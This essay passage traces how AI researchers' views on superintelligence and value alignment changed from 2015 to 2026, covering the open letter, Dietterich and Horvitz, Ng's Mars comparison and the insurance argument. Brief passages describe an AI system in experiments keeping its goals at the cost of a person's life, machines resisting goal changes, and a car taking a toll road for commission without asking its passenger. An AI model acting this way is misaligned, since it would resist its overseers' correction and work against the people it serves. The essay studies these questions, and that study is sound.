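- A mild letter about beneficial AI attracts 18 of the worried researchers and 48 of the others. Of its 66 signers, 27 percent are worried, which is only slightly more than the 20 percent in the whole group.
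- A blunt letter about extinction attracts 14 of the worried researchers and 4 of the others. It has only 18 signers, but 78 percent of them are worried.

The 2015 letter was mild, so a researcher's signature on it showed very little about whether they feared superintelligence, as Horvitz's remark confirms. Eight years later, more than 350 people signed a blunt one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). Hinton and Hassabis signed both, but only their signatures on the second show that they took extinction seriously.

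The early signatures are better evidence on two other points. The signers accepted that getting AI systems to do what people want is a research problem that could be worked on now, and they were willing to say so in public alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Russell had found far less interest among his colleagues in the late 1990s. By the end of 2015, AAAI's magazine had printed the letter and the priorities document. It ran the letter as correspondence, not as the society's endorsement, but publication made it harder for members to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

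Signing the letter also took only a minute and committed nobody to writing a paper, so the signatures are not evidence of how many signers would ever work on the problem.

### LeCun, Hinton and Bengio since 2015

The three pioneers of deep learning are a good test of how little the letter revealed, because they have so much else in common. They developed the same technique and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for it. *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) studies their opinions on AI's dangers by analyzing long interviews with all three.

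In 2015 LeCun and Bengio expressed similar views. Popular Science reported LeCun's view that human-level AI was a difficult, perhaps hopeless goal, so superintelligence was not worth worrying about for the foreseeable future. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) reports that in December he declined to discuss human-level intelligence because "I don't know what that means really." Bengio was a little more open about the distant future, but he too thought the present danger came from frightened people.

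Bengio now gives the kind of warning that he once worried about. CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* in November 2026. Fortune reports that he wants independent outsiders to examine how AI companies test for safety. He has also cited experiments in which an AI system had to choose between keeping its goals and avoiding a person's death, and sometimes chose to keep its goals. The experiments offered no third choice, so they do not show how often such behavior would occur in normal use. But they are relevant to Bostrom's claim that a capable machine has reason to resist a change of goal, which was supported only by argument in 2015.

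Hinton's views moved in the same direction, and he had signed the extinction statement by May 2023. The 2015 letter should not be taken as evidence of these later fears, since Bengio's own words from that March show that he did not hold them when he signed it.

LeCun's view of the danger has hardly changed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". Later that October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, and opposed calls to slow development. According to Park's *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction* (2026, in Korean), he argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, that developers can adjust language models to avoid dangerous answers, and that progress comes gradually in many separate fields, so no machine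 will suddenly acquire overwhelming powers. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

His point about gradual progress is serious, because slow improvement would give people time to correct a bad goal. The comparison with jets is less reassuring. Aircraft became safe through decades of crashes and investigations, but Bostrom worried about a failure that people could not correct afterward.

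LeCun has become more definite about what machines will eventually do, telling Manyika, another signer who had spoken in Puerto Rico, that there was "no question" they would one day match humans in every domain. He thinks today's systems come nowhere near even animals in understanding the physical world and planning, so he now wants to build a different kind, which *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also describes. Such a system would use a world model to predict the results of each action it might take. A person would specify a target state, and the system would search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. Somebody must still choose that target, so the problem with Russell's self-driving car would remain.

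## Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz: nearer risks first

Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz are listed second and third among the open letter's signers, after Stuart Russell. In January 2015 Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Horvitz, who had been its president when the 2009 panel met, ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory. Signers of the letter were free to decide which dangers mattered most. About two weeks after its release, Dietterich and Horvitz published their own ranking, which put the failures of ordinary AI systems well ahead of superintelligence.

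*Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) was a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which tries to interest funders in ambitious computing research. In October a revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine for computing professionals.

### Four familiar engineering and social problems

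In the October article, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risks seem "very small and far in the future". But they thought it more important to concentrate on five nearer risks, which were growing as society let computers make high-stakes decisions. They included bugs, cyberattacks, shared autonomy and economic disruption.

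Bugs in ordinary software have already caused deaths, and engineers test the programs in autopilots and spacecraft with great care. Testing is harder for a system that learns its behavior, especially when it meets a situation nobody foresaw. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted research on self-monitoring, in which a second process compares the system's behavior with the designer's core intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm if the two differ. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, lists a $200,000 FLI award to Dietterich for related work on detecting anomalies. The weakness of self-monitoring is that someone has to specify the designer's intentions, and the monitor will not protect cyclists, for example, if that person forgets to include them.

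An attacker could use a cyberattack to tamper with an AI system's training data or utility function, changing what the system pursues even if the designer had specified the goal perfectly. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested using machine learning to recognize malware, and self-monitoring to detect abnormal behavior inside the system. They did not want AI to control high-stakes decisions until people were confident that it could survive a large-scale attack.

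In shared autonomy, control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. Airline accidents, such as Dietterich and Horvitz's example of China Airlines Flight 006, have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation. A car on a motorway covers about 150 meters in the five seconds its driver might need to look up and work out what is wrong. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems that predict when a person will have to take control and supply the critical information in time.

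The economic risk is that automation will destroy jobs and concentrate wealth. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and typical wages. They called for work with economists and political scientists on policies to share the gains.

They also warned that an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesize biological molecules could do great harm without being very intelligent, if people neither monitored it nor built in safeguards. Jaron Lanier had made a similar point about drones.

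### The car that must hurry to the airport

The remaining risk, which Dietterich and Horvitz called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, is the most closely related to value alignment. In Goethe's poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it, so the house floods. In their modern version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" A car that took this literally might drive at 125 mph and endanger everyone on the road. Russell had used much the same example.

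Dietterich and Horvitz then wrote that many of the frightening scenarios about superintelligence are "variations on this theme", because the people in them have failed to tell the machine correctly how to behave. That description fits Bostrom's paperclip factory and his machine that makes people happy with electrodes, but not the case of a criminal who asks for a computer virus and gets exactly that.

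Even where the two problems share a cause, they need not be equally hard. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015) quotes Russell's view that the danger lies in "the combination of value misalignment with increasingly capable decision-making systems". A passenger in a speeding car can hit the brake and word the next request more carefully. Goethe's apprentice had forgotten the word that stops the broom, and when he split the broom with an axe, both halves went on fetching water. The airport example leaves out this loss of control, which is what worried Bostrom.

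Dietterich and Horvitz considered the problem an old one with a known kind of remedy. In their view, a system that works with people must reason about what those people intend instead of carrying out commands literally, and must judge whether most people would consider the requested behavior "normal" or "reasonable". When unsure, it must stop and "ask for directions", and it must always be open for feedback.

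Some invented figures show how a car could decide when to ask its passenger a question. The car can take a toll road that costs $15 and saves ten minutes. There is a 30 percent chance that the passenger is about to miss her flight, in which case the toll road leaves her $50 better off after the toll. Otherwise the time is worth nothing to her and she loses $15. Answering a question annoys her as much as losing $1.

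- If the car takes the toll road without asking, the expected value to her is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 15, or $4.50.
- If it asks first and follows her answer, the expected value is 0.3 × 50 − 1, or $14.
- If it takes the ordinary road without asking, the value is zero.

The car should therefore ask. If it were 99 percent sure that she was late, going ahead would be worth $49.35 and asking only $48.50, so it should take the toll road at once. The method is sensible, but it depends on how well the car estimates its own uncertainty, because an overconfident car will not ask.

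The test of what most people find reasonable works well for driving, where people have settled expectations. It is less useful in an emergency, when the right behavior may be unusual, or for a plan so new that people have no opinion of it, as many of a superintelligence's plans might be.

### Why would the car ask at all?

The calculation above works because the car adds up what each choice is worth to the passenger. Suppose instead that the manufacturer made a deal with the toll company, and the car maximizes its commission of $5 per toll trip.

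| Action | Expected value to the passenger | Expected commission |
|---|---|---|
| Take the toll road without asking | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| Ask first | $14.00 | $1.50 |
| Take the ordinary road | $0 | $0 |

Two cars with the same beliefs about what a passenger wants can act differently. One that aims to serve her asks before taking a toll road, while one that aims to maximize commission takes it without asking. Inferring intentions and asking for directions tell a system what people want, so the remedy helps only if the system already aims to do what they want. Dietterich and Horvitz assumed that it does. Ernest Davis's proposal had the same gap, since a system can understand what people want without aiming to do it.

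The assumption was reasonable for the machines they had in mind. Engineers write a car's decision rule, and customers or regulators can make them change it if it is unfair to passengers. The assumption is less safe for a machine capable enough to resist the change. "Always be open for feedback" amounts to a demand for corrigibility, but Dietterich and Horvitz did not explain how to build a machine that would meet it. MIRI did not know how either, and still treated this as an open problem.

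Dietterich later came closer to Russell's account. In his presidential address to AAAI, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), he used the airport command as an example of "misspecified goals", which he called a particularly serious form of human error. He also warned that optimization assumes the objective is correct, and that the highest score often lies at the edge of what is possible, where the system's model is most likely to be wrong. This resembles Russell's warning that an optimizer will push neglected variables to extremes. But Dietterich then put misspecified goals aside and devoted the address to gaps and errors in a system's model of the world, especially the "unknown unknowns" that it leaves out.

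### What computational complexity rules out

People can correct a badly instructed machine more easily if its abilities grow slowly, so the argument also depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had formally studied the idea in any depth, but they doubted it because it conflicts with what researchers know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity describes how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

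*How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for Edge, gives the argument in more detail (Dietterich, 2015). Nearly all interesting reasoning problems, such as proving theorems or finding the best strategy in a game, are NP-hard. As far as researchers knew, finding an exact solution to such a problem takes work that grows exponentially with the problem's size. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 61 million billion trips, and a computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost two years to try them all. A computer a million times faster could handle only 24 cities in the same time.

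Complexity is therefore a reason to doubt that a machine could solve every hard problem exactly just by thinking faster. Other researchers used the same argument in 2015. Peter Norvig, in an essay that MIRI excerpted, wrote that some problems will remain unsolved for lack of computing power, however clever the solver is. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that Littman also used NP-completeness, a closely related idea, to argue against the fear of "runaway intelligence". The argument still has supporters, including Adams (2026) in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*.

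However, these limits apply to exact solutions of the hardest cases. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay replying to such arguments, points out that programs have solved the round-trip problem for as many as 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, they have found a trip within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Such programs succeed by exploiting the structure of the problem and accepting nearly perfect answers. The essay also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who observed that the same limits plausibly apply to human brains. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", using better but still imperfect rules of thumb.

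Dietterich knew about such shortcuts, and his Edge essay treats complexity as an obstacle that a machine might overcome. He thought an intelligence explosion would require a system to repeat four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, because reasoning alone seldom produces new scientific knowledge.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that get around the exponential growth in work.
3. It designs and builds new computers and algorithms that use those structures.
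4. It gives its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

He considered the first and third steps feasible, and said that few computer scientists would claim to have found all the shortcuts in the second. He saw the fourth as the dangerous one, and in 2015 he knew of no system that had carried it out. He argued that an explosion would not happen by accident, but that "we cannot rule out the possibility". In a video that Communications of the ACM released with the October article, he said the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction was misleading, because there was no reason to expect a threshold at which enough "smartonium" in one place would set off an explosion.

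As a safeguard, Dietterich proposed limiting the resources a system can give to the machines it designs. He thought this was easy in practice because engineers do it whenever they test a new device. He dismissed stories about a devious system talking people into giving it more. But a system might not need to be devious, because if its creations were profitable, their owners would have their own reasons to give them more computers.

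In the October article, Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that self-design could still produce "significant jumps in competencies". A large jump could happen without an explosion, as in a simple model that *Complexity no Bar to AI* takes from the writer Ramez Naam, who was arguing against an explosion. Suppose people have a research ability of 1 and can build a machine with an ability of 2. If the difficulty of building a machine rises with the square of its ability, a machine with ability *x* can build one with ability 2√*x*. The next machines then have abilities of about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4 without reaching it.

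This process levels off, as Naam said, but at four times the ability of the people who started it. The model also holds computing power fixed. If ten times the computing power let each machine handle ten times the difficulty, the ceiling would be 40 times their ability. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises with the square of ability or with some other power. For value alignment, the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence, because a machine could become too capable to correct long before it reached any limit set by complexity.

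### What changed between January and October

Dietterich and Horvitz kept nearer risks first in both versions but rewrote much of what they said about the distant ones.

| Subject | January 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | Three: programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice | Five, with shared autonomy and economic effects added |
| The car | Drives at 300 mph "while running over pedestrians" | Drives at 125 mph, putting pedestrians and other drivers at risk |
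| Superintelligence scenarios | All the examples are failures of instruction | "Many" are variations on a failure of instruction |
| Long-term danger | Doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact" | "Deeper study is also needed" of superintelligence and other ways of losing control |
| AI in charge of dangerous systems | Not until there is a high degree of assurance that it will behave safely | Researchers must work to ensure that it behaves safely |

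The January count of three risks understates the overlap, because Dietterich and Horvitz had already discussed accidents in which pilots took over from autopilots but had not numbered this as a separate risk.

Their treatment of superintelligence changed more. By October they had dropped the comparison with science fiction. They now wrote that if research found a significant risk of even temporary losses of control, the field must develop safety practices to reduce it. They also recommended more meetings like the 2009 panel. Linn's article on Microsoft's website, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing*, quotes their sentence about investigating loss of control before listing the nearer risks.

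The January version was stricter on one point. It opposed putting AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without strong assurance of safety, a position that would have delayed some products. In October, Dietterich and Horvitz required confidence only in the systems' resistance to cyberattacks. The October article does not mention the earlier post, so the reasons for these changes are unknown.

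### Did the January post dismiss long-term risk?

The sentence about science fiction started an argument among readers online. One critic posted an extract that stopped mid-paragraph, right after that sentence, under a title that other readers considered misleading. Another reader pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz go on to write "we still have a great deal of work to do" in the same paragraph, and call for research and funding in the next. The critic removed the title and added the missing lines, but replied that the two had still written the sentence about science fiction.

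The missing lines do not settle the question. In them, Dietterich and Horvitz ask for more work on programming errors, cyberattacks and bad instructions, which shows that they supported safety research but not that they were concerned about superintelligence. A third reader, who agreed with the second, cited the two men's signatures on the open letter, but these also show only support for safety research.

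The critic's more serious complaint was that Dietterich and Horvitz had not considered whether superintelligence would make control a different, harder problem. They had called bad instructions an old problem, yet their remedies required machines to understand what is reasonable and to notice their own misunderstandings. No system in 2015 could do either reliably. The critic suspected that Dietterich and Horvitz did not really believe superintelligence was possible.

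That suspicion was wrong about Dietterich. In his Edge essay from the same month, he could not rule out an intelligence explosion. Another participant noted that a superintelligence that developed slowly would be less dangerous, but that the January post never argued this. The October passage on complexity comes closer.

Press coverage added to the confusion. The critic listed the BBC among the outlets covering the post, but the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* is about a video Horvitz made after winning an AAAI prize. In it he denied that people would lose control of AI, though he thought AI systems could become conscious and worried about how much they might infer from people's private data. In March, an Oregon State University press release reported that Dietterich still considered the idea of machines becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate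 people closer to science fiction than fact. He thought the biggest risk was that complex algorithms "may not always work".

In January, both men seem to have thought doomsday scenarios unrealistic while supporting research on safer systems. By October they were also asking for research on superintelligence, although they still thought the danger was probably small and remote.

### Their later positions

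Horvitz eventually signed a much stronger warning, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which bluntly warns of extinction. Norvig signed it too. Around the same time, Horvitz and Dietterich joined other current and former presidents of AAAI in a milder letter that does not mention extinction. It lists errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and encourages researchers to study both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI.

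*A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) still focuses mostly on nearer risks. Horvitz names biosecurity, false information, fairness, reliability and privacy among the recognized risks, and does not single out loss of control. He acknowledges that researchers poorly understand what current AI systems can do. He also cites his own recent work on what designers of AI assistants can learn from aviation. He and Dietterich had drawn one of their five risks from aviation's problems with handing over control.

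## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Dietterich and Horvitz ranked superintelligence below nearer risks but still wanted people to study it. Andrew Ng doubted that anyone could usefully study it yet. Ng had taught AI at Stanford, helped start the research team Google Brain and co-founded the online course company Coursera before becoming chief scientist at Baidu. In early 2015 he compared preventing evil AI with preventing overpopulation on Mars. The comparison became one of the most quoted replies to Musk and Hawking, though later versions mostly leave out the reason he gave.

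### The interview of February 2015

The comparison spread widely in March 2015, but Ng had already made it in February, in an interview with the news site Fusion. Splinter now hosts the text as *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub's link to the original, under the same title, is dated February 27, 2015.

Ng told the interviewer that he saw no "realistic path" from the software that people like him were shipping to software that would "turn evil". He said that computers were becoming more intelligent, which helped with search engines and self-driving cars, but that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to sentience.

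The interviewer asked whether Ng expected sentient AI in 40 years. Ng gave no date but said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and offered machine translation as evidence. English-to-Chinese systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

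Ng compared working on the threat of evil AI to working on pollution on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, Mars may have colonists, pollution may be killing them, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. He would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Perhaps some AI would turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. He worried more about jobs, which machines might take much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers.

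### From 90 words to 12

The Mars passage in the interview is about 90 words long. By March 2016 Ng had cut it to 12. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him telling a conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." The short version replaces *working* on a problem with *worrying* about it. In 2015 Ng had explained how he chose to spend his research time, but the 2016 version suggests that the concern itself is silly. He then said, more mildly, that he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject, but "I don't want to be on it".

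According to Lynch (2017), Ng used almost the same sentence at Stanford a year later and again spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, this time until AI might become sentient.

*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version of Ng's comparison that drops "today" and adds "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." It contrasts this with a letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Such weapons need neither human-level intelligence nor evil intentions, so the paper applies Ng's comparison to a question that nobody asked him in the Fusion interview.

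The added words also change Ng's reason. "Not productive" means that people don't yet know enough to begin, while "plenty of time" is a forecast that they can safely wait.

### Which claims depend on the date?

Ng made five claims in the interview. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that human-level AI had been only 20 years away.

| Ng's claim in February 2015 | If human-level AI were 20 years away |
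|---|---|
| Nobody can see a path from current software to harmful intent | Unaffected, because it describes the software of 2015 |
| Human-level AI needs different algorithms | Could still be true, if someone found them soon |
| The danger may be hundreds of years off | Probably false |
| Nobody can work on the danger productively now | Could still be true, if safety methods depend on the missing algorithms |
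| Job losses deserve the attention | Still a reason to study jobs, but a weaker reason to study nothing else |

The claim about harmful intent has the same weakness as Brooks's argument that machines want nothing. Dafoe and Russell (2016) repeated Russell's answer to Brooks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni. They argued that the danger comes from an optimizer more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, not from malice. They added that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960 and that nobody had solved it.

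Ng's forecast is also compatible with machines causing harm by accident rather than malice. He expected them to reach novel conclusions in ways people could no longer follow, and thought this would look like "sparks of brilliance". Tom Mitchell had told GiveWell a year earlier that a system whose reasoning people could not follow could do harm nobody had anticipated.

The evidence from translation shows that machines learned less efficiently than people, but with enough text and computing power they might still match people without learning as people do.

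### The argument from home insurance

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had published an answer to the claim that the problem was far off a month before the interview. The January 23, 2015 version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* compares research on long-term safety to home insurance, which homeowners buy because the chance of a fire is not negligible, even though they don't expect one. In the same way, the three argued, a "non-negligible" chance that researchers will build broadly human-level AI in the foreseeable future is enough to justify a modest research budget.

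To show how risky it is to call such a chance negligible, they cited two confident experts, Ernest Rutherford and Richard Woolley. Russell had already used Rutherford's 1933 remark that atomic power was "moonshine" against Brooks. Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the following year, but Woolley was less wrong than Rutherford, because no person has yet traveled to another planet. Ng was more careful than either of them, since his words "maybe hundreds", "maybe thousands" and "I don't know" did not rule out an earlier date.

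Invented figures can illustrate the insurance argument. Let *p* be the chance that machines capable of causing a catastrophe arrive within 50 years. Suppose that if nobody prepares, their arrival has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Suppose also that a research program costs $10 million, as much as Musk gave FLI, and reduces that 10% chance by a fraction *r*. The program's expected benefit is *p* × 0.1 × *r* × $100 trillion.

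| Chance the machines arrive (*p*) | Share of disasters prevented (*r*) | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $4.99 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $90 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $0 |
| 50% | 0 | $0 | −$10 million |
| 1% | 0 | $0 | −$10 million |

If a skeptic puts *p* at 1 percent instead of 50 percent, the benefit falls fiftyfold but is still ten times the program's cost. Distance alone is therefore a reason to reject the program only if *p* is below 0.1 percent.

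Ng's other objection concerns *r*. If research in 2015 could not prevent any disasters, the program wastes its whole budget, whether *p* is 1 percent or 50 percent. The insurance argument does not refute this objection because it assumes that the policy will pay out, as homeowners know theirs will. Nobody in 2015 had a safety method for superintelligence that they knew would work.

Homeowners must also buy their policy before the fire, but researchers may be able to wait. Suppose people in 2040 know how the dangerous machines work and can do in one year what would have taken ten in 2015. Then *r* should include only the disasters that a program starting in 2040 would fail to prevent. Ng evidently thought that number was close to zero. In another interview from the first half of 2015, he said he could not tell what would happen in five years and asked how anyone could "productively worry"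 about a planet where nobody had set foot.

Another difficulty is that a $100 trillion loss is so large that even a tiny guess for *r* justifies the spending. The same method would justify work on almost any imaginable remote catastrophe, so supporters of alignment research needed to point to particular projects that might plausibly help.

### Replies about timing

In March 2015, users of *LessWrong*, an online forum with many readers sympathetic to MIRI, discussed the interview under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"). One participant thought it was accurate to say that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively, "even after looking into the issue". Another distinguished three disputes, over whether intelligence and goals are independent, whether the danger is near, and whether machines turn evil as they do in films. This participant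 pointed out that none of the three addressed Ng's objection that he saw no "fruitful open problem".

One participant said MIRI was not sure that dangerous AI would come soon, but thought nobody should be confident of having all the time they need. Another compared AI to fire, which people used without waiting for proof that it was safe, even though it burned them from the start. The reply was that people on a planet covered in dry forest should have waited. The underlying disagreement was about whether the first serious accident would leave anyone able to learn from it.

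In October 2019, Russell answered Ng by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody would know in advance how long the work would take.

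The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the objection that there is "plenty of time", but a weaker answer to the objection that the work is "not productive". Astronomers could track an asteroid and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect, whereas researchers in 2015 had no such description of a superintelligent machine.

Russell thought the Mars comparison persuaded people partly because nobody is likely to move billions of humans to Mars, whereas the world was already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race there "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat".

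This comes closer to answering Ng, since engineers who know that people need oxygen can design an air supply long before launch. But researchers had no equally clear list of what a safe superintelligence needs, and Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that the lack of a technical framework was the main barrier to research. Ng similarly saw no well-defined problem, but he took that as a reason to work on something else, while Russell thought the first job was to define the problem.

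### Ng's own method on the agenda

The priorities document did suggest places to start, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. The document says this "may offer a viable approach" to giving powerful machines human values, and cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. Ng had therefore helped develop one of the suggested methods fifteen years before he said he did not know how to work on the problem.

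Ng's paper is evidence against his claim, because it gave researchers equations and algorithms they could extend in 2015. However, he and Pieter Abbeel had used the method to teach machines tasks such as driving, not to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests that ordinary research can produce tools for safety without anyone having superintelligence in mind. The document says only that the method "may" work, and researchers had not yet fixed its known weaknesses.

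Later research gives more support to Russell, because work on learning human preferences became useful well within a decade of the Fusion interview. In 2017 a group that included Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind trained software by asking people which of two short clips of its behavior they preferred, then inferring a reward from their answers. This method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, and developers later used similar methods to train chatbots.

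Nobody has shown that such methods would control a machine far more capable than its makers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous, irreversible results.

### Hundreds of years, decades or two years

By late 2026, well-known people in AI were arguing about whether human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), had already arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the age of AGI had begun, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, agreed. Legg disputed this. In September he repeated his forecast of a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks to the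 *Financial Times*.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. DeepMind reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, while OpenAI has used it for one that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg thought Astra didn't meet even OpenAI's definition.

Ng's forecast is longer, but as of March 2026 it was decades rather than centuries, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). The change may be smaller than it looks, because his "hundreds of years" in 2015 referred to AI turning evil, and he had declined to say when human-level AI would arrive. Yet the Fusion interviewer had asked about a 40-year period ending in 2055, and AGI that is "decades" away could easily arrive by then. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will arrive about 13 years after the interview.

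Ng's translation example is also dated. Language models now translate well, though they are still trained on far more text than any person could read. Their basic design dates from 2017, two years after the interview, so Ng was right that new ideas were coming, though it is debatable whether they count as "significantly different".

### Job losses and science fiction

Ng has changed his mind about jobs. In 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income or, because he was not sure the United States was ready for one, paying people to study. At Stanford in 2017 he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job displacement, which he said Silicon Valley needed to own up to.

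His recent letters in a newsletter from his company DeepLearning.AI take a different position. In The Batch (2025) he reassures an 18-year-old that people will have plenty of work to do for decades. In The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026) he calls overblown stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging", and points to strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3 percent. He now says AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate the threat to jobs, as well as the threat of extinction. However, the news pages of the same issue describe the signals as conflicting and cite Stanford research that found falling employment among workers exposed to AI, including software developers.

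Researchers who followed Ng's ranking in 2015 would have spent a decade studying job loss, a danger he now considers overblown. The work would still have been reasonable, since they could not have known how the job market would develop without studying it. But the same defense applies to early work on superintelligence.

Ng's conclusion about extinction has hardly changed, though he now says more about the people who disagree with him. His Halloween 2023 letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, warns that sensational claims are scaring young people away from the field. A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, also in The Batch, he argued that some well-informed people hold such views because they have incentives to predict doom.

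Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng also estimated the risk, telling a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a little below the figures US regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-10-million chance of it has an expected cost of $8 billion. Research that removed a thousandth of that risk would be worth $8 million, slightly less than the $10 million program in the insurance example. So even with Ng's odds, the case against a small program depends heavily on how much the research would reduce the risk.

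Most recently, on September 17, 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk are "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. The new wave of warnings had begun nine days earlier, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views. Four months before the post, Ng had written that fears of extinction had lost their force.

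Companies may well benefit from such fears, but their motives are not evidence of whether the danger is real. Those motives also poorly explain why a researcher would quit and attack his own employer. Constantin adds that *The Next Web*, the news site that published the article, had found people imitating the resignation post, not coordinating a campaign.

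## The first workshops and research grants

Andrew Ng said in February 2015 that he did not know how to work productively on the threat of evil AI. A month earlier, researchers had presented papers on parts of the problem at a workshop in Austin, Texas. In July, FLI announced 37 research grants. Papers and research projects take months of work, unlike signing the open letter. How much they show about the mainstream depends on who did the work and whether it concerned value alignment.

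### Fourteen papers in Austin

AAAI held the workshop on AI and ethics on January 25, 2015. According to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015), it was one of 16 workshops at the society's annual conference. Toby Walsh, an early signer of the open letter, edited the papers. dblp's bibliography page *AAAI Workshop* lists 14 of them. Based mainly on their titles, these papers fall into three groups.

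| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | 5 | Machines that accept correction; machines that corrupt their own reward |
| Ethics for present-day machines | 6 | Whether a system may lie to persuade someone; proving that a robot follows ethical rules |
| Social effects and teaching | 3 | The future of work; teaching AI ethics through science fiction |

Five of the papers, more than a third, concerned value alignment, but most of their authors already belonged to the small group asking for such research. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, wrote one paper alone and another with three MIRI researchers. Max Tegmark of FLI, Bill Hibbard, and Kaj Sotala, who had studied AI predictions with Armstrong, wrote one each. The open letter cannot have prompted any of these papers, since it came out only two weeks before the workshop.

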